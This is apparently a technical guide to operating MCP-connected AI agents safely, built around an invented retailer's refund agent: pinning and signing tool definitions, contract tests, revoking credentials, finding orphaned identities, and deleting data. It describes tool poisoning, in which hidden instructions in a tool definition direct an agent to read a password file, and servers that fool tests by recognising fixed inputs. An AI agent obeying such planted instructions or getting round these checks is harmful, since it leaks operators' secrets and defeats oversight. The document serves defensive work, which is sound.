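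Security researchers call a malicious change to a tool after approval a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists several forms, including swapped descriptions, redirected addresses, backdoored code and compromised dependencies. Checking a digest of the tool's definition detects only the swapped description. The operator can also pin the server's address to guard against redirection, but backdoored code and compromised dependencies may leave everything the client sees unchanged.

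### How common and how harmful tool changes are

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, two-thirds of them for software development. Over that period, tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of usage, estimated from downloads. A faulty tool definition is therefore more likely than before to lead to a wrong action rather than a wrong answer. The count does not measure how often tools change.

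Other studies do, and their results depend heavily on which servers they include:

- *MCPEvol-Bench* examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the first versions, developers had modified 32.5% and removed 22.1% by the latest.
- Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or address. Among them, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a move from a takeover.
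- Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 servers and found 1,197 changes to input schemas. At least 76 added or widened a field that affects what the agent may act on, where data goes or how a command runs. These were concentrated in a few servers.

Bharti's finding that most registry entries never changed is compatible with these figures, because the study covered 89 days and included servers that had published only one version. For the refund agent, the history of the courier's own server is a better guide than any of these averages.

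Most clients do not ask for approval again after a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026, including developer kits, applications and mcp-scan. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for new approval when a tool's input schema widened. Vercel's AI SDK can report changed tools, but only if the developer turns on this check.

Even well-intentioned changes to tools can make agents less reliable. *MCPEvol-Bench* used a language model to alter 123 servers to imitate real updates, and gave agents the same tasks before and after the changes. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference.

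Evidence on deliberate attacks is inconsistent. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's definition, such as an order to read a password file first. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 registered servers for known patterns of such instructions and found none. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers over the internet in July 2026 and recorded 47 findings under tool poisoning. The studies examined different servers by different methods, and a pattern search misses disguised instructions. Overt poisoning therefore seems rare in the registry, but the rate across all servers is unknown.

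In September 2025, the company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an email tool on the public package registry npm, had begun to send a hidden copy of every email to an outside address after fifteen versions that worked normally. The attacker had added one line of code, which a digest of the tool's definition would not have revealed. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also reports data leaks in deployed MCP systems.

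### A refund tool that switches from euros to cents

Suppose the retailer also runs the refund agent in Ireland, where the payment company provides the refund tool over MCP and limits each refund to €200. The payment company then changes the unit of the amount field.

| Part of the invented definition | Approved | New |
|---|---|---|
| Name | issue_refund | issue_refund |
| Type of "amount" | Number | Integer |
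| Description of "amount" | Refund in euros | Refund in cents |
| Digest | 4c19 | d7a0 |

If the model uses the approved definition but the server already expects cents, the model sends a €60 refund as "60" and the customer receives €0.60. The server accepts the call because 60 is a valid integer. Only non-integer amounts, such as 59.99, would produce an error.

The opposite mismatch can arise if the payment company later goes back to euros while the model still has the cents definition. The model then sends a €60 refund as "6000", and the €200 limit stops it. But it sends a €1.50 refund as "150", which is under the limit, so the customer receives €150.

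These mismatches are possible because a tool call contains the tool's name and values but doesn't identify the definition the model read. Kim and Kang changed a tool's default recipient while calls were waiting for human approval. All 12 waiting calls went to the new recipient.

The operator can prevent this with seven steps:

1. **Pin the approved definitions.** The operator stores the full text of every definition, its digest, the list of tools and the server's address. Servers may return tools in any order, so the operator sorts them by name before computing a digest of the list. A server may also show different tools to different accounts, so the operator fetches the list with the agent's own credentials.
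2. **Compare at every fetch.** MCP no longer has sessions, so "at each connection" now means each time the client requests the list. The comparison takes place before the model sees the list and doesn't depend on a change notice.
3. **Block on a mismatch.** The new digest is d7a0 instead of 4c19, so the software hides the refund tool from the model and refuses any call already prepared. Staff issue refunds in the meantime. Continuing with the approved text would be dangerous, because the operator can keep the old definition but not the old tool.
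4. **Show the reviewer the difference.** The reviewer sees the two changed lines rather than the whole definition, along with every other place that uses the field. In this case, those are an example in the agent's instructions and a rule in the retailer's software that rejects any amount above 200.
5. **Test.** In the payment company's test environment, the agent refunds €1.23, and the tester checks that the payment record shows exactly €1.23. The operator then replays old refund requests.
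6. **Reapprove.** The head of refunds signs the digest of a configuration that contains the new definition, the corrected example and a software limit of 20,000 cents. These changes have to go live together. With the old limit of 200, the agent could refund at most €2.
7. **Adjust the grants.** The retailer confirms that the payment company's own limit is still €200 and did not become 200 cents. If an update removes a tool, the operator also revokes its grant.

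If the comparison runs at every fetch but the client reuses a list for five minutes, the client can call a tool that has changed since the last check. For tools that move money, the client can fetch a fresh list before each call. This shortens the gap to moments, but the server could still change the tool between the check and the call.

### Signed tool definitions

A pin shows that a definition has changed since approval. A signature could also show who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The tool's provider signs each definition together with its version number and the permissions it needs. The client then:

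1. rejects the definition if the signature is invalid;
2. asks the user to approve any tool it has not seen before;
3. asks again if the version number has increased;
4. asks again if the version is the same but the content has a different digest;
5. applies the operator's policy if the version is older than the approved one.

In the refund example, a valid signature would show that the change to cents came from the payment company and not from an intruder without its signing key. The retailer's software might still not be ready for cents. The provider can also include a digest of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that changing the description requires a new version. But if the provider alters the code without updating that description, the signature remains valid.

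Bhatt and colleagues have built a prototype, but MCP has not adopted the scheme. A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest of every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes it as still open on 1 May 2026, and the list of changes in the July revision includes neither digests nor signatures for tools. The charter of MCP's security interest group covers whether a change after approval should count as a versioning matter, a reason for new approval or a security event.

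Some companies are adding checks around the protocol instead. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between agents and tool servers and raises an alert when a tool's schema differs from a stored copy. According to Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Microsoft also plans to require signed code and declared privileges in a registry of MCP servers for Windows. An operator can pin tool definitions without waiting for these checks, because pinning requires nothing from the server.

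### Whether pinning delays security fixes

A security fix often leaves the definition unchanged, so a pinned definition does not delay it. Kim and Kang compared two versions of a server for Git, a tool for managing code. The newer version rejected a crafted value that could create a file on the machine in the older one, yet the relevant definition was identical in both. DBHub, a database server, similarly received a fix for a fault that had let calls change data in read-only mode. If a provider hosts such a server, the fix reaches every customer immediately.

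Pinning can cause delay, such as when a fix changes a tool's definition and the operator's software blocks the tool until someone reviews it. Microsoft's Azure server made such a change when it introduced a setting that keeps new resources off the public network by default. In such a case, the retailer would lose the tool for a few hours but would not be running the vulnerable version.

The risk is greater if the operator installs the server itself and pins the package, because the old, vulnerable version keeps running until someone approves the new one. As with other urgent fixes, the operator can suspend the tool while a reviewer tests the new version. Installing every update automatically would avoid the delay, but an operator who did this would also have received the malicious version of postmark-mcp.

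### Whether reviewers read what they approve

As with memory notes, reviewers may stop reading if they get too many requests, and pinning can generate a lot of them. Ameur and colleagues counted how many times each rule would have asked for a new approval of an existing tool across their 39 servers over 21 months:

| Rule | Requests for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about any change to the definition | 2,004 | Most requests |
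| Ask about any change to the input schema | 1,197 | Misses altered descriptions |
| Ask if the change might widen what the agent can do (SchemaCaps) | 645 | Misses altered descriptions and some altered meanings |
| Ask only if old calls might stop working | 617 | Misses new powers |

The SchemaCaps rule requires approval far less often than full pinning and still catches every widening that the schema reveals. However, it would silently accept the change from euros to cents, because it ignores descriptions and the new schema looks narrower than the old one, since every integer is also a number. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that a server can change a tool's behaviour while narrowing its schema. They also warn that 645 approval requests could still lead people to approve without reading, and they did not test the rule with real users.

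These totals overstate the work for a small agent. Of the 2,004 requests, 1,895 came from third-party servers, and one of those servers had added the same two fields to 37 tools, which a reviewer could assess as a single change. The refund agent has only six tools, so its operator can pin every tool that can move money or send data and use a looser rule for read-only tools.

Sorting changes automatically by field name is less reliable. One such filter found at most 60% of the sensitive fields, and a quarter of the fields it flagged were not sensitive. With six tools, the operator can list the sensitive fields by hand.

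Reviewers are more likely to read a request if they have to do something specific with it. For the cents change, the approval form could require the reviewer to enter the amount that arrived in the test payment, rather than just click "approve". The operator can also occasionally submit a false change that a careful reviewer should refuse, and record how often reviewers approve one. This measures attention directly, but the software must never put a false change into service.

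### Changes that no digest shows

A contract test sends a tool fixed inputs and checks that the results still match those the operator recorded when it approved the tool. The operator repeats the test on a schedule. For the courier's tool, one input could be an old parcel that arrived damaged. If the tool now returns "delivered", its behaviour has changed.

*ProbeID* measured how often such changes occur in a small sample. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools on 16 real servers began to respond differently to the same inputs, despite fixed version numbers and with no sign of malice. Three were weather tools that returned new data. To avoid this kind of change, the courier test should use a parcel whose status is final. Three others changed after a reinstall, because their software accepted a range of versions of another library and the reinstall brought in a newer one that worded its errors differently.

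As in a trial release, a small sample can miss a rare fault. If a change affects 5% of parcels, 20 randomly chosen test parcels have a 64% chance of revealing it and 60 have a 95% chance. In *ProbeID*'s experiments, exact comparison accepted a changed tool about 15% of the time with 8 inputs and never with 64 or more. These figures exclude two changed tools that always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the change.

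The same checks partly protected an agent. Altered tools returned wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks without the checks and in 9 with them. The agent's task success score was perfect in both cases, so an operator could not have detected the problem from that score alone. A dishonest server, like a dishonest model provider, could recognise fixed test inputs, so the operator should select inputs at random each time from a larger, secret set.

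Contract tests run the tool, so the operator needs a test account for refunds, which may not behave exactly like the live service. A daily €1.23 refund to one of the retailer's own cards would test the live service at little cost.

Signed builds allow a more direct check of a server that the operator installs. The operator records the digest of the exact package and of every library it uses, and a build attestation links the package to its source code. Recording the libraries would have prevented the changes after a reinstall. A signature gives no protection if the publisher turns malicious, but an operator who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have kept the harmless code until someone reviewed the update. These checks don't work for the courier's server, because the retailer cannot inspect what runs there.

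Limits outside the model reduce the damage from changes that every check has missed. Surapani and colleagues argue for allowing or refusing each tool call separately, at a point the model does not control. For the refund agent, the retailer could use that point to block any refund larger than the price of the order. This would stop a €150 payment on a €20 lamp, which the €200 limit allows. It would not stop a payment of €0.60 instead of €60, so the retailer should also compare the refunds its agent intended with the payment company's records every day.

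Limits on single calls also miss harm that builds up over many calls, which Surapani and colleagues identify as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. A simple partial solution is to cap the day's total refunds. If the retailer normally refunds €3,000 a day and sets the cap at €5,000, a faulty tool can overpay by a few thousand euros before the software stops it and alerts a person.

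## Granting, reviewing and revoking identities and permissions

The $200 refund limit applies to whoever uses the credential behind it, including a thief or an agent that the retailer stopped using months ago. Access lasts until it expires or someone revokes it in the system that enforces it, even if the agent has no work left. The hypothetical refund agent's nine grants depend on four credentials, and staff have to revoke each credential in a different place.

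| Grants (invented) | System that enforces them | Credential | How to end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders, send email, create cases | Retailer's order, email and case systems | One-hour token from the retailer's identity provider | Disable the agent at the identity provider and wait up to an hour |
| Read passages, read notes, write notes | Retailer's database | Password of a database account | Change the password |
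| Read deliveries | Courier | API key with no expiry date | Revoke the key in the courier's settings |
| Read payments, create refunds of up to $200 | Payment company | 90-day token | Revoke the token at the payment company |

The identity provider confirms who is signing in and issues tokens for the retailer's own software. Disabling the agent there ends only three of the nine grants. The other six, including the one that lets the agent pay out money, keep working until someone revokes them at the database, the courier and the payment company.

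### How access outlives its purpose

Shared accounts make it hard to remove one user's access without affecting the others. Suppose a nightly stock report uses the same database account as the refund agent. Changing the password when the agent retires would break the report, so staff may leave the password unchanged, and every old copy of it would keep working.

Some agents sign in with an employee's account. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) points out that services often log such an agent's calls as if the employee had made them. When the employee leaves, closing the account would stop the agent, which gives the company a reason to keep the account open. South recommends tokens that identify both the agent and the person who authorized it, so that the company can revoke the agent's access without revoking the person's.

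To connect an outside tool, an operator often gives its supplier a token, which the supplier stores on its own servers. If the operator stops using the tool but forgets to revoke the token, the supplier still has access. Developers may also leave copies of the token in test scripts and backups.

Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, can have their own credentials. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to examine photographs of damaged goods, revoking the refund agent's token may not affect the sub-agent's. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. This makes delegation convenient, but the issuer may not know which copies exist. South calls revocation in such delegation chains a largely unsolved problem.

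Finally, the people who know why an agent has a permission eventually change jobs. If the head of refunds leaves and nobody takes over, no one can say whether the agent still needs to read payment history. The permission then stays in place because removing it might break something.

### What surveys have found

Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under employees' identities, and 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access management, paid for the survey of 228 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions, according to SecurityBrief, while the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, analysed the answers.

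In the same survey, 15% of respondents did not know who was responsible for agents' access (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). A lack of named owners may also slow revocation. Zorz's *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (2026) describes a survey of 214 company leaders for NewCore in which two-thirds could not cut off an agent in a single step. Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to be able to do so. The survey cannot show that naming owners caused the difference, since a well-organised company might both name owners and be able to cut off agents in one step.

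Only 21% of the 418 respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey had a formal process for removing agents. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped to write it. Reviews were much more common, at 68%, but only 19% of respondents were highly confident that they fully retired their agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's page on the report.

Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations in a survey with Oasis Security had no policies for creating AI identities. BriefGlance's *AI Identity Security Lags, Exposing Enterprises to Growing Risk* gives the sample size as 383 and reports that 24% took more than a day to replace credentials.

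Most of these sponsors sell products for the problems they asked about, and people who already worry about agents may be more likely to respond. The percentages are therefore rough, but the surveys consistently indicate that organisations put more effort into granting and reviewing access than into ending it.

### From first grant to review

The retailer can avoid most of these problems if access expires unless a named person renews it. Before the refund agent gets a credential, its registry entry should name an owner, such as the head of refunds, and a deputy. Surapani and colleagues would also record the agent's model, memory stores, document sources and permitted tools, whether it may create sub-agents, and which actions need human approval.

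The entry also needs a purpose specific enough to rule out other uses. "Answer questions about returns and pay refunds under the returns policy" excludes sending marketing emails, whereas "customer service" might not. Each grant then gets an expiry date, such as six months away.

Grants should be as narrow as the enforcing system allows. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "email.send" does not restrict who receives the email or what it contains. The retailer's email system could let the agent write only to the address on the order. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a token describe a single transaction, such as one $60 refund on one order, but the payment company would have to support it.

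*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines just-in-time provisioning as granting access when a task needs it and revoking it automatically when the task ends. An agent that holds no access between tasks has what the paper calls zero standing privilege. The refund agent would then have no payment token for a thief to copy while it was answering questions about parcels.

An agent needs some credential to request its other credentials. Surapani and colleagues propose a starting identity that shows which program is asking but carries no permission to act. A separate service then checks the customer, the policy and the proposed refund before issuing the payment token. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, can supply the starting identity and replace it automatically every few minutes or hours. South notes that SPIFFE relies on control of the infrastructure where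 the program runs, so it works less well between companies.

At each periodic review, the owner should see when the agent last used each grant. A list of permissions alone gives the owner no reason to remove any of them, so the owner is likely to renew them all. If the refund agent has not read payment history for three months, the owner can remove that grant and restore it if the agent turns out to need it.

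### The four states of an agent

Surapani and colleagues distinguish four states in an agent's life. The table applies them to the refund agent.

| State | What the agent may do | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet; it has an owner and a purpose and awaits approval | None that permit work |
| Active | Handle customers within its grants | Valid |
| Suspended | Nothing until a review ends | Blocked in every system; the list of grants stays on record |
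| Retired | Nothing, permanently | All revoked; the registry entry and logs remain |

To suspend the agent, staff have to block all four credentials as well as pause its software.

Separate states also keep staff from confusing revocation with deletion. An auditor investigating a refund after the agent has retired still needs to know who owned it and what it could do. But South recommends permanently deleting the identity, because a revoked identity that stays registered may keep trust relationships that an attacker could revive. The retailer can address both concerns by deleting the agent's accounts in the working systems and keeping its registry entry, marked as retired. The retailer should never reuse the old identifier, since a new agent could inherit a permission that was never removed.

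### Which changes need renewed approval

An approval covers a particular agent doing a particular job. Surapani and colleagues want new approval, or narrower permissions, when an agent gains a tool, when a tool's definition changes or when the agent delegates to a sub-agent. They also list a change of prompt or model among the triggers for revocation. Applied to every edit, that rule would cut off the refund agent whenever someone reworded its greeting. The operator can instead match the response to the change:

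| Change to the invented refund agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff reword its greeting | Ordinary review of the edit; grants stay the same |
| A new model replaces the old one | Suspend the refund grant for the new version until it passes the upgrade tests |
| The email tool gains a "bcc" field | Approve the email grant again, or block the field |
| It starts to cancel orders as well | Approve a new purpose and review all nine grants |
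| It may now create sub-agents | Approve this separately, with a limit on what each sub-agent may do |
| Its owner leaves | The deputy accepts responsibility or the agent is suspended |
| A credential leaks, or someone poisons its memory | Revoke or suspend immediately, then investigate |

A new task for an agent should get the widest review, even if it needs no new permission. For example, an agent that can already send email from the refunds address could start sending advertisements from it, and no permission check would block them.

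### How revocation travels

OAuth usually uses two tokens. The agent's software sends an access token with each request. When that token expires, the software sends a longer-lived refresh token to the authorization server, which returns a new access token.

An operator revokes an agent's access by having the authorization server invalidate its tokens. If the operator revokes only the access token, the agent may be able to get another with the refresh token. Revoking the refresh token stops renewal, but an existing access token may keep working. Many systems check an access token's signature and expiry date without contacting the authorization server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. A system that checks with the server on every request can refuse a revoked token immediately, but it depends on the server being available.

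OAuth revocation also doesn't cancel the courier's API key or the database password, because the authorization server didn't issue either one. Systems can use two other standards to send each other instructions.

Companies use SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, to create, update and remove accounts in many services from one place, for example when employees join or leave. A draft extension adds a record type called AgenticIdentity, so that an agent can have its own attributes, owners and group memberships. To remove an agent, the identity provider would send each connected service a DELETE request for that record. This would remove the agent and all its permissions only in services that support the extension and link every key to the agent's record, although South expects it to work everywhere. If the courier doesn't use SCIM, its key is unaffected.

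The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework sends notices of security events rather than account records. If the retailer suspends the refund agent after a leak, its identity provider can notify connected services within moments, and they can then end the agent's sessions. This is faster than waiting for tokens to expire, but the payment company has to subscribe to the notices and act on them. A related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, sends direct instructions such as "Unauthorize".

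Otsuka and colleagues found that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to removal. For now, the operator needs a list like the one at the start of this section, with instructions for each credential. After each revocation, staff can try a harmless request with the old credential and record the refusal.

### How long a forgotten token keeps working

If nobody can renew a token, the access it leaves after retirement is

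exposure = (expiry or revocation, whichever comes first) − retirement

Suppose the payment company issues the refund agent's 90-day token on day 0, and the retailer retires the agent on day 10 without revoking the token. The exposure lasts 80 days, or two days if someone notices and revokes the token on day 12. With a one-hour token, the exposure lasts at most one hour, even if nobody notices.

If an agent is equally likely to be retired at any point in its token's life, a 90-day token leaves an average of 45 days of access after retirement, and a one-hour token leaves 30 minutes.

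A refresh token can undo this advantage. If the agent's one-hour token comes with a 90-day refresh token, whoever holds the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens for the remaining 80 days. Some servers also issue a new refresh token at each renewal, and if each new one lasts another 90 days, access can continue indefinitely.

South argues that time limits alone suit agents poorly because software can do a lot in a short time, and suggests also limiting the number of uses. A payment token that allows at most 20 refunds of up to $200 each caps the loss at $4,000, no matter how late the revocation takes effect.

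### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The tokens worked without the chat agent, so the attack did not depend on how the agent behaved.

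According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other software. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft held these tokens, so a break-in at Salesloft also exposed its customers' Salesforce data. Most customers probably thought of Drift as just an approved app.

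Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the Salesforce thefts from 8 to 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. But Drift also held tokens for other services. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had used some of these to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. They then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

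The type of credential determined who could revoke access. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens by changing its own client keys. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in the third-party system it gave access to.

According to a timeline published by Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, the attacker first entered the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August. The export took just over three minutes, so even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for it. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the tokens stopped working.

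The stolen data could still be misused after Drift's access was revoked, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious use. It also disabled the Drift user account, removed Salesloft's software, and began replacing its connected services' secrets weekly.

SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes access that remained after it was no longer needed. SpyCloud, a security company, was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but a token still linked Drift to SpyCloud's Salesforce account. SpyCloud ended that access after learning of the incident. An expiry date tied to its Drift contract could have ended the access earlier.

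### Finding orphaned identities

The five-country guidance recommends comparing registered agents with running ones. This comparison can miss an agent that has stopped running and has no registry entry, even if its credentials still work. Checking both groups against a list of all valid credentials reveals such an agent.

| Registered | Running | Valid credential | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
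| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal operation | Check that the owner and grants are current |
| Yes | Yes | No | It uses a borrowed or shared credential, or its calls are failing | Find out how it signs in |
| Yes | No | Yes | Idle, or retired without revocation | Ask the owner; revoke if it has no current purpose |
| Yes | No | No | Awaiting approval, or properly retired | Check the recorded state |
| No | Yes | Yes | A shadow agent, which someone deployed without registering it | Suspend it until it has an owner and approval |
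| No | Yes | No | A shadow agent on a borrowed or shared credential, or one that needs no access | Trace the account it uses |
| No | No | Yes | An orphaned identity | Revoke the credential and search its logs for recent use |

An agent can appear on all three lists and still be orphaned. If the head of refunds leaves and nobody takes over, the refund agent has no accountable owner, even though it still works normally. The operator should also compare the owners' names with the list of current employees.

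The last row shows what happens if the retailer deletes the refund agent's software and registry entry on day 10 but does nothing else. The token still works until day 90, because the payment company checks it only against its own records. With the registry entry deleted, staff who find the token in June can't look up whose it was.

The list of credentials is the hardest to compile. The retailer has to collect it from the identity provider, the database, the courier and the payment company, and each credential needs a label that links it to one agent. This isn't possible when agents share an account. The list of running agents can also be misleading. An agent that runs only at the end of each month will look retired on the 15th, so the operator should base the list on at least a full month of activity.

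Organisations often overestimate how complete their lists of agents are. In the NewCore survey, most leaders were confident that they could list every agent at their company, yet six in ten of those leaders had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access.

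Punishing people for every unregistered agent may make the lists of agents less reliable. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome procedures drive people to create agents in secret. Registering is easier than copying a colleague's key if a short form gives developers a temporary credential with limited permissions within minutes.

### Automatic expiry and essential work

Expiry dates limit the damage from access that nobody remembered to revoke, but they can also stop an agent that people depend on. If the refund agent's payment token expires on a Saturday and its owner is on holiday, customers may wait until Monday for their money. In a hospital, an agent that checks for dangerous test results could stop without anyone noticing.

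In a survey whose sponsors had no role in its design, SANS (2026) found that only 8% of organisations replace most of their service-account credentials and API keys every 90 days. SC Media's *Survey* reports that fear holds many teams back from doing so. Caution is reasonable when nobody knows what else uses a credential, but waiting can make the problem worse because more programs may come to depend on it.

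An operator can reduce the conflict between frequent expiry and the work of renewal by giving credentials and grants separate expiry dates. Software can automatically replace a one-hour token as long as the grant behind it is current. The grant's owner should decide every six months whether to renew it, because if software renews the grant too, a forgotten agent can keep its access indefinitely.

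Short-lived tokens make the agent depend on the server that issues them. If the agent renews a one-hour token every 30 minutes, it can keep working through a server outage of at least 30 minutes. An eight-hour token renewed every four hours extends that to at least four hours, but may leave the agent with access for up to eight hours after it is retired. For the refund agent, the retailer could use one-hour tokens for payments and eight-hour tokens for reading orders, because a stolen payment token can do more harm in the same time.

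An agent's grants can expire in stages. The retailer could warn the owner and deputy 30 days, seven days and one day in advance. If neither responds, the refund grant ends first. The agent can still look up orders and open cases, while staff pay the refunds. The remaining grants end two weeks later. Customers wait longer during those two weeks, but the agent can no longer pay out money under a grant that nobody has renewed.

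Where even a short interruption could injure someone, a person on duty should be alerted when the agent's grant reaches its expiry date, and access should continue. That person might extend the grant once, for seven days, and record the reason. A second extension would need approval from someone more senior. The operator would be accepting some extra risk to avoid a more dangerous interruption, so it should allow this only for agents whose owners can name the harm that stopping them would cause.

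Staff can also test what an expiry would break by disabling a credential for ten minutes on a quiet weekday. If the nightly stock report fails because it uses the refund agent's database account, they can give the report its own account before retiring the agent.

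## Retiring an agent and disposing of its data

Suppose the retailer in the invented example replaces its refund agent. Switching off the old agent takes a minute, but its credentials, scheduled jobs and customer data remain until someone deals with each one. Some of these steps can't be undone, so their order matters.

### The order of work

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends finding out what depends on an agent before removing it. At the retailer, a weekly warehouse report might read the cases that the agent opens. Once the owners of such systems have had notice, the retirement has nine steps:

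1. Stop new tasks by sending new customers to staff or to the new agent. Otherwise the list of open tasks keeps growing.
2. Finish open tasks or hand them over. The agent still has its access, so it can pay the refunds it has promised. Staff take over whatever is left after a week.
3. Suspend access. The agent can then change nothing, including its own memory, while staff copy the evidence. They can still lift the suspension if they find a task they missed.
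4. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the final manifest, logs, approvals and list of grants to storage that the agent's team cannot alter, and check for any legal duty to keep data.
5. Revoke every credential permanently.
6. Remove schedules and callbacks. A callback is an address that another system contacts when something happens, such as a delivery. After revocation, a job that nobody listed fails and leaves a refused request in the logs, which helps staff to find it.
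7. Dispose of the data.
8. Verify the disposal and the revocations.
9. Close the record, with the owner's signature and a registry entry marked as retired.

| Steps in the wrong order | What goes wrong for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| Revocation before handover | A promised $150 refund fails, and nobody is responsible for it |
| Disposal before preserving evidence | The customer with the broken lamp complains, and nobody can establish why the refund was only $60 |
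| Disposal before removing schedules | A nightly job recreates the deleted summaries from another copy of the conversations |
| Closing the record before revocation | The payment token still works but has no owner on record |
| Closing the record before backups expire | Someone restores a backup, and the customer notes come back |

If a credential has leaked, suspension comes first and the open conversations have to wait.

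### Where the data lies

One fact about a customer can exist in many forms. *MemLeak* (2026) lists text entries, embeddings, images, graph links and facts the system has derived. After a deletion, the remaining images were enough to reconstruct 12.0% of the deleted facts. Customers' photographs of broken lamps therefore belong in the inventory along with their messages.

| Place | How to delete | Possible evidence |
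|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Delete by identifier, including attachments | Searches for the identifiers return nothing |
| Memory notes | Delete the notes and any table of earlier versions | Search of the raw database files |
| Search index | Destroy the index files; build any successor's index afresh | List of documents in the new index |
| Caches | Clear them and restart the software | A repeated request goes to the source again |
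| Summaries | Delete them, or rewrite them from the records that remain | Links from each summary to its sources |
| Logs | Delete the content and keep the digests | The hash chain still verifies |
| Backups | Wait for them to expire, or destroy their keys | A failed attempt to restore one |
| Fine-tuned weights | Delete the model and all its saved versions | The provider's list of stored models |
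| Model provider's copies | Use its deletion function and contract terms | Written confirmation with dates |
| Tool owners' copies | Send a deletion request | A notice of what they deleted and kept |

The Australian Government's criteria for retiring agents likewise cover processes, memory, tools and logs. None of the evidence in the table can rule out the existence of another copy. For the last two rows, the operator's only evidence is the other company's statement.

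An empty memory page is particularly weak evidence that an agent's data has been deleted. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave invented personal details to five commercial assistants, deleted all memory and chat history, and asked about the details again. On average across the tests, ChatGPT still disclosed 17.8% of the details, Replika 15.4%, Copilot 10.4%, Gemini 3.7% and Claude 2.1%. Before the deletion, specific questions had also revealed far more than the memory pages showed users. The study used only two invented users, so the percentages are rough.

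Search indexes often mark an entry as deleted without erasing it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from the database ChromaDB and then extracted all 500 embeddings from its files. Software that turns embeddings back into text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places in a set of short biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. An attacker needs a copy of the database files to do this, and an old backup is enough.

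Reusing such an index for the new agent can also cause problems. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) shows that a search can still compare queries with deleted embeddings while hiding them from the results, and proposes a certificate for each query that lists the embeddings the search used. According to *Ghost Echoes* (2026), a deleted record can also still affect which other records the search finds. An index built from scratch should avoid both problems, because it never contained the deleted record.

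### Following one record into its copies

Suppose a customer wrote to the refund agent, "I'm in hospital until Friday, please leave the lamp with my neighbour at number 12", and now wants the retailer to delete the message. The operator traces it as follows:

1. It looks up everything that its records link to the message. It finds a memory note about the neighbour, a weekly summary for staff that mentions the hospital, and a help article in which an editor quoted the message.
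2. It repeats the search for each of these. The article leads to a passage and its embedding, and the note leads to a second summary. The operator continues until it finds nothing new.
3. It deletes the note and rewrites the article and both summaries from their other sources. It then makes a new passage and embedding from the corrected article.
4. It searches all stores for distinctive words, such as "number 12", in case a copy has no link.

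Deleting only the original message does little to remove copies of its contents. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in conversations and could recover about 20% of them from summaries, whether or not they had deleted the original message. Rewriting the summaries, emptying them or redacting the code each reduced the recovery rate to zero.

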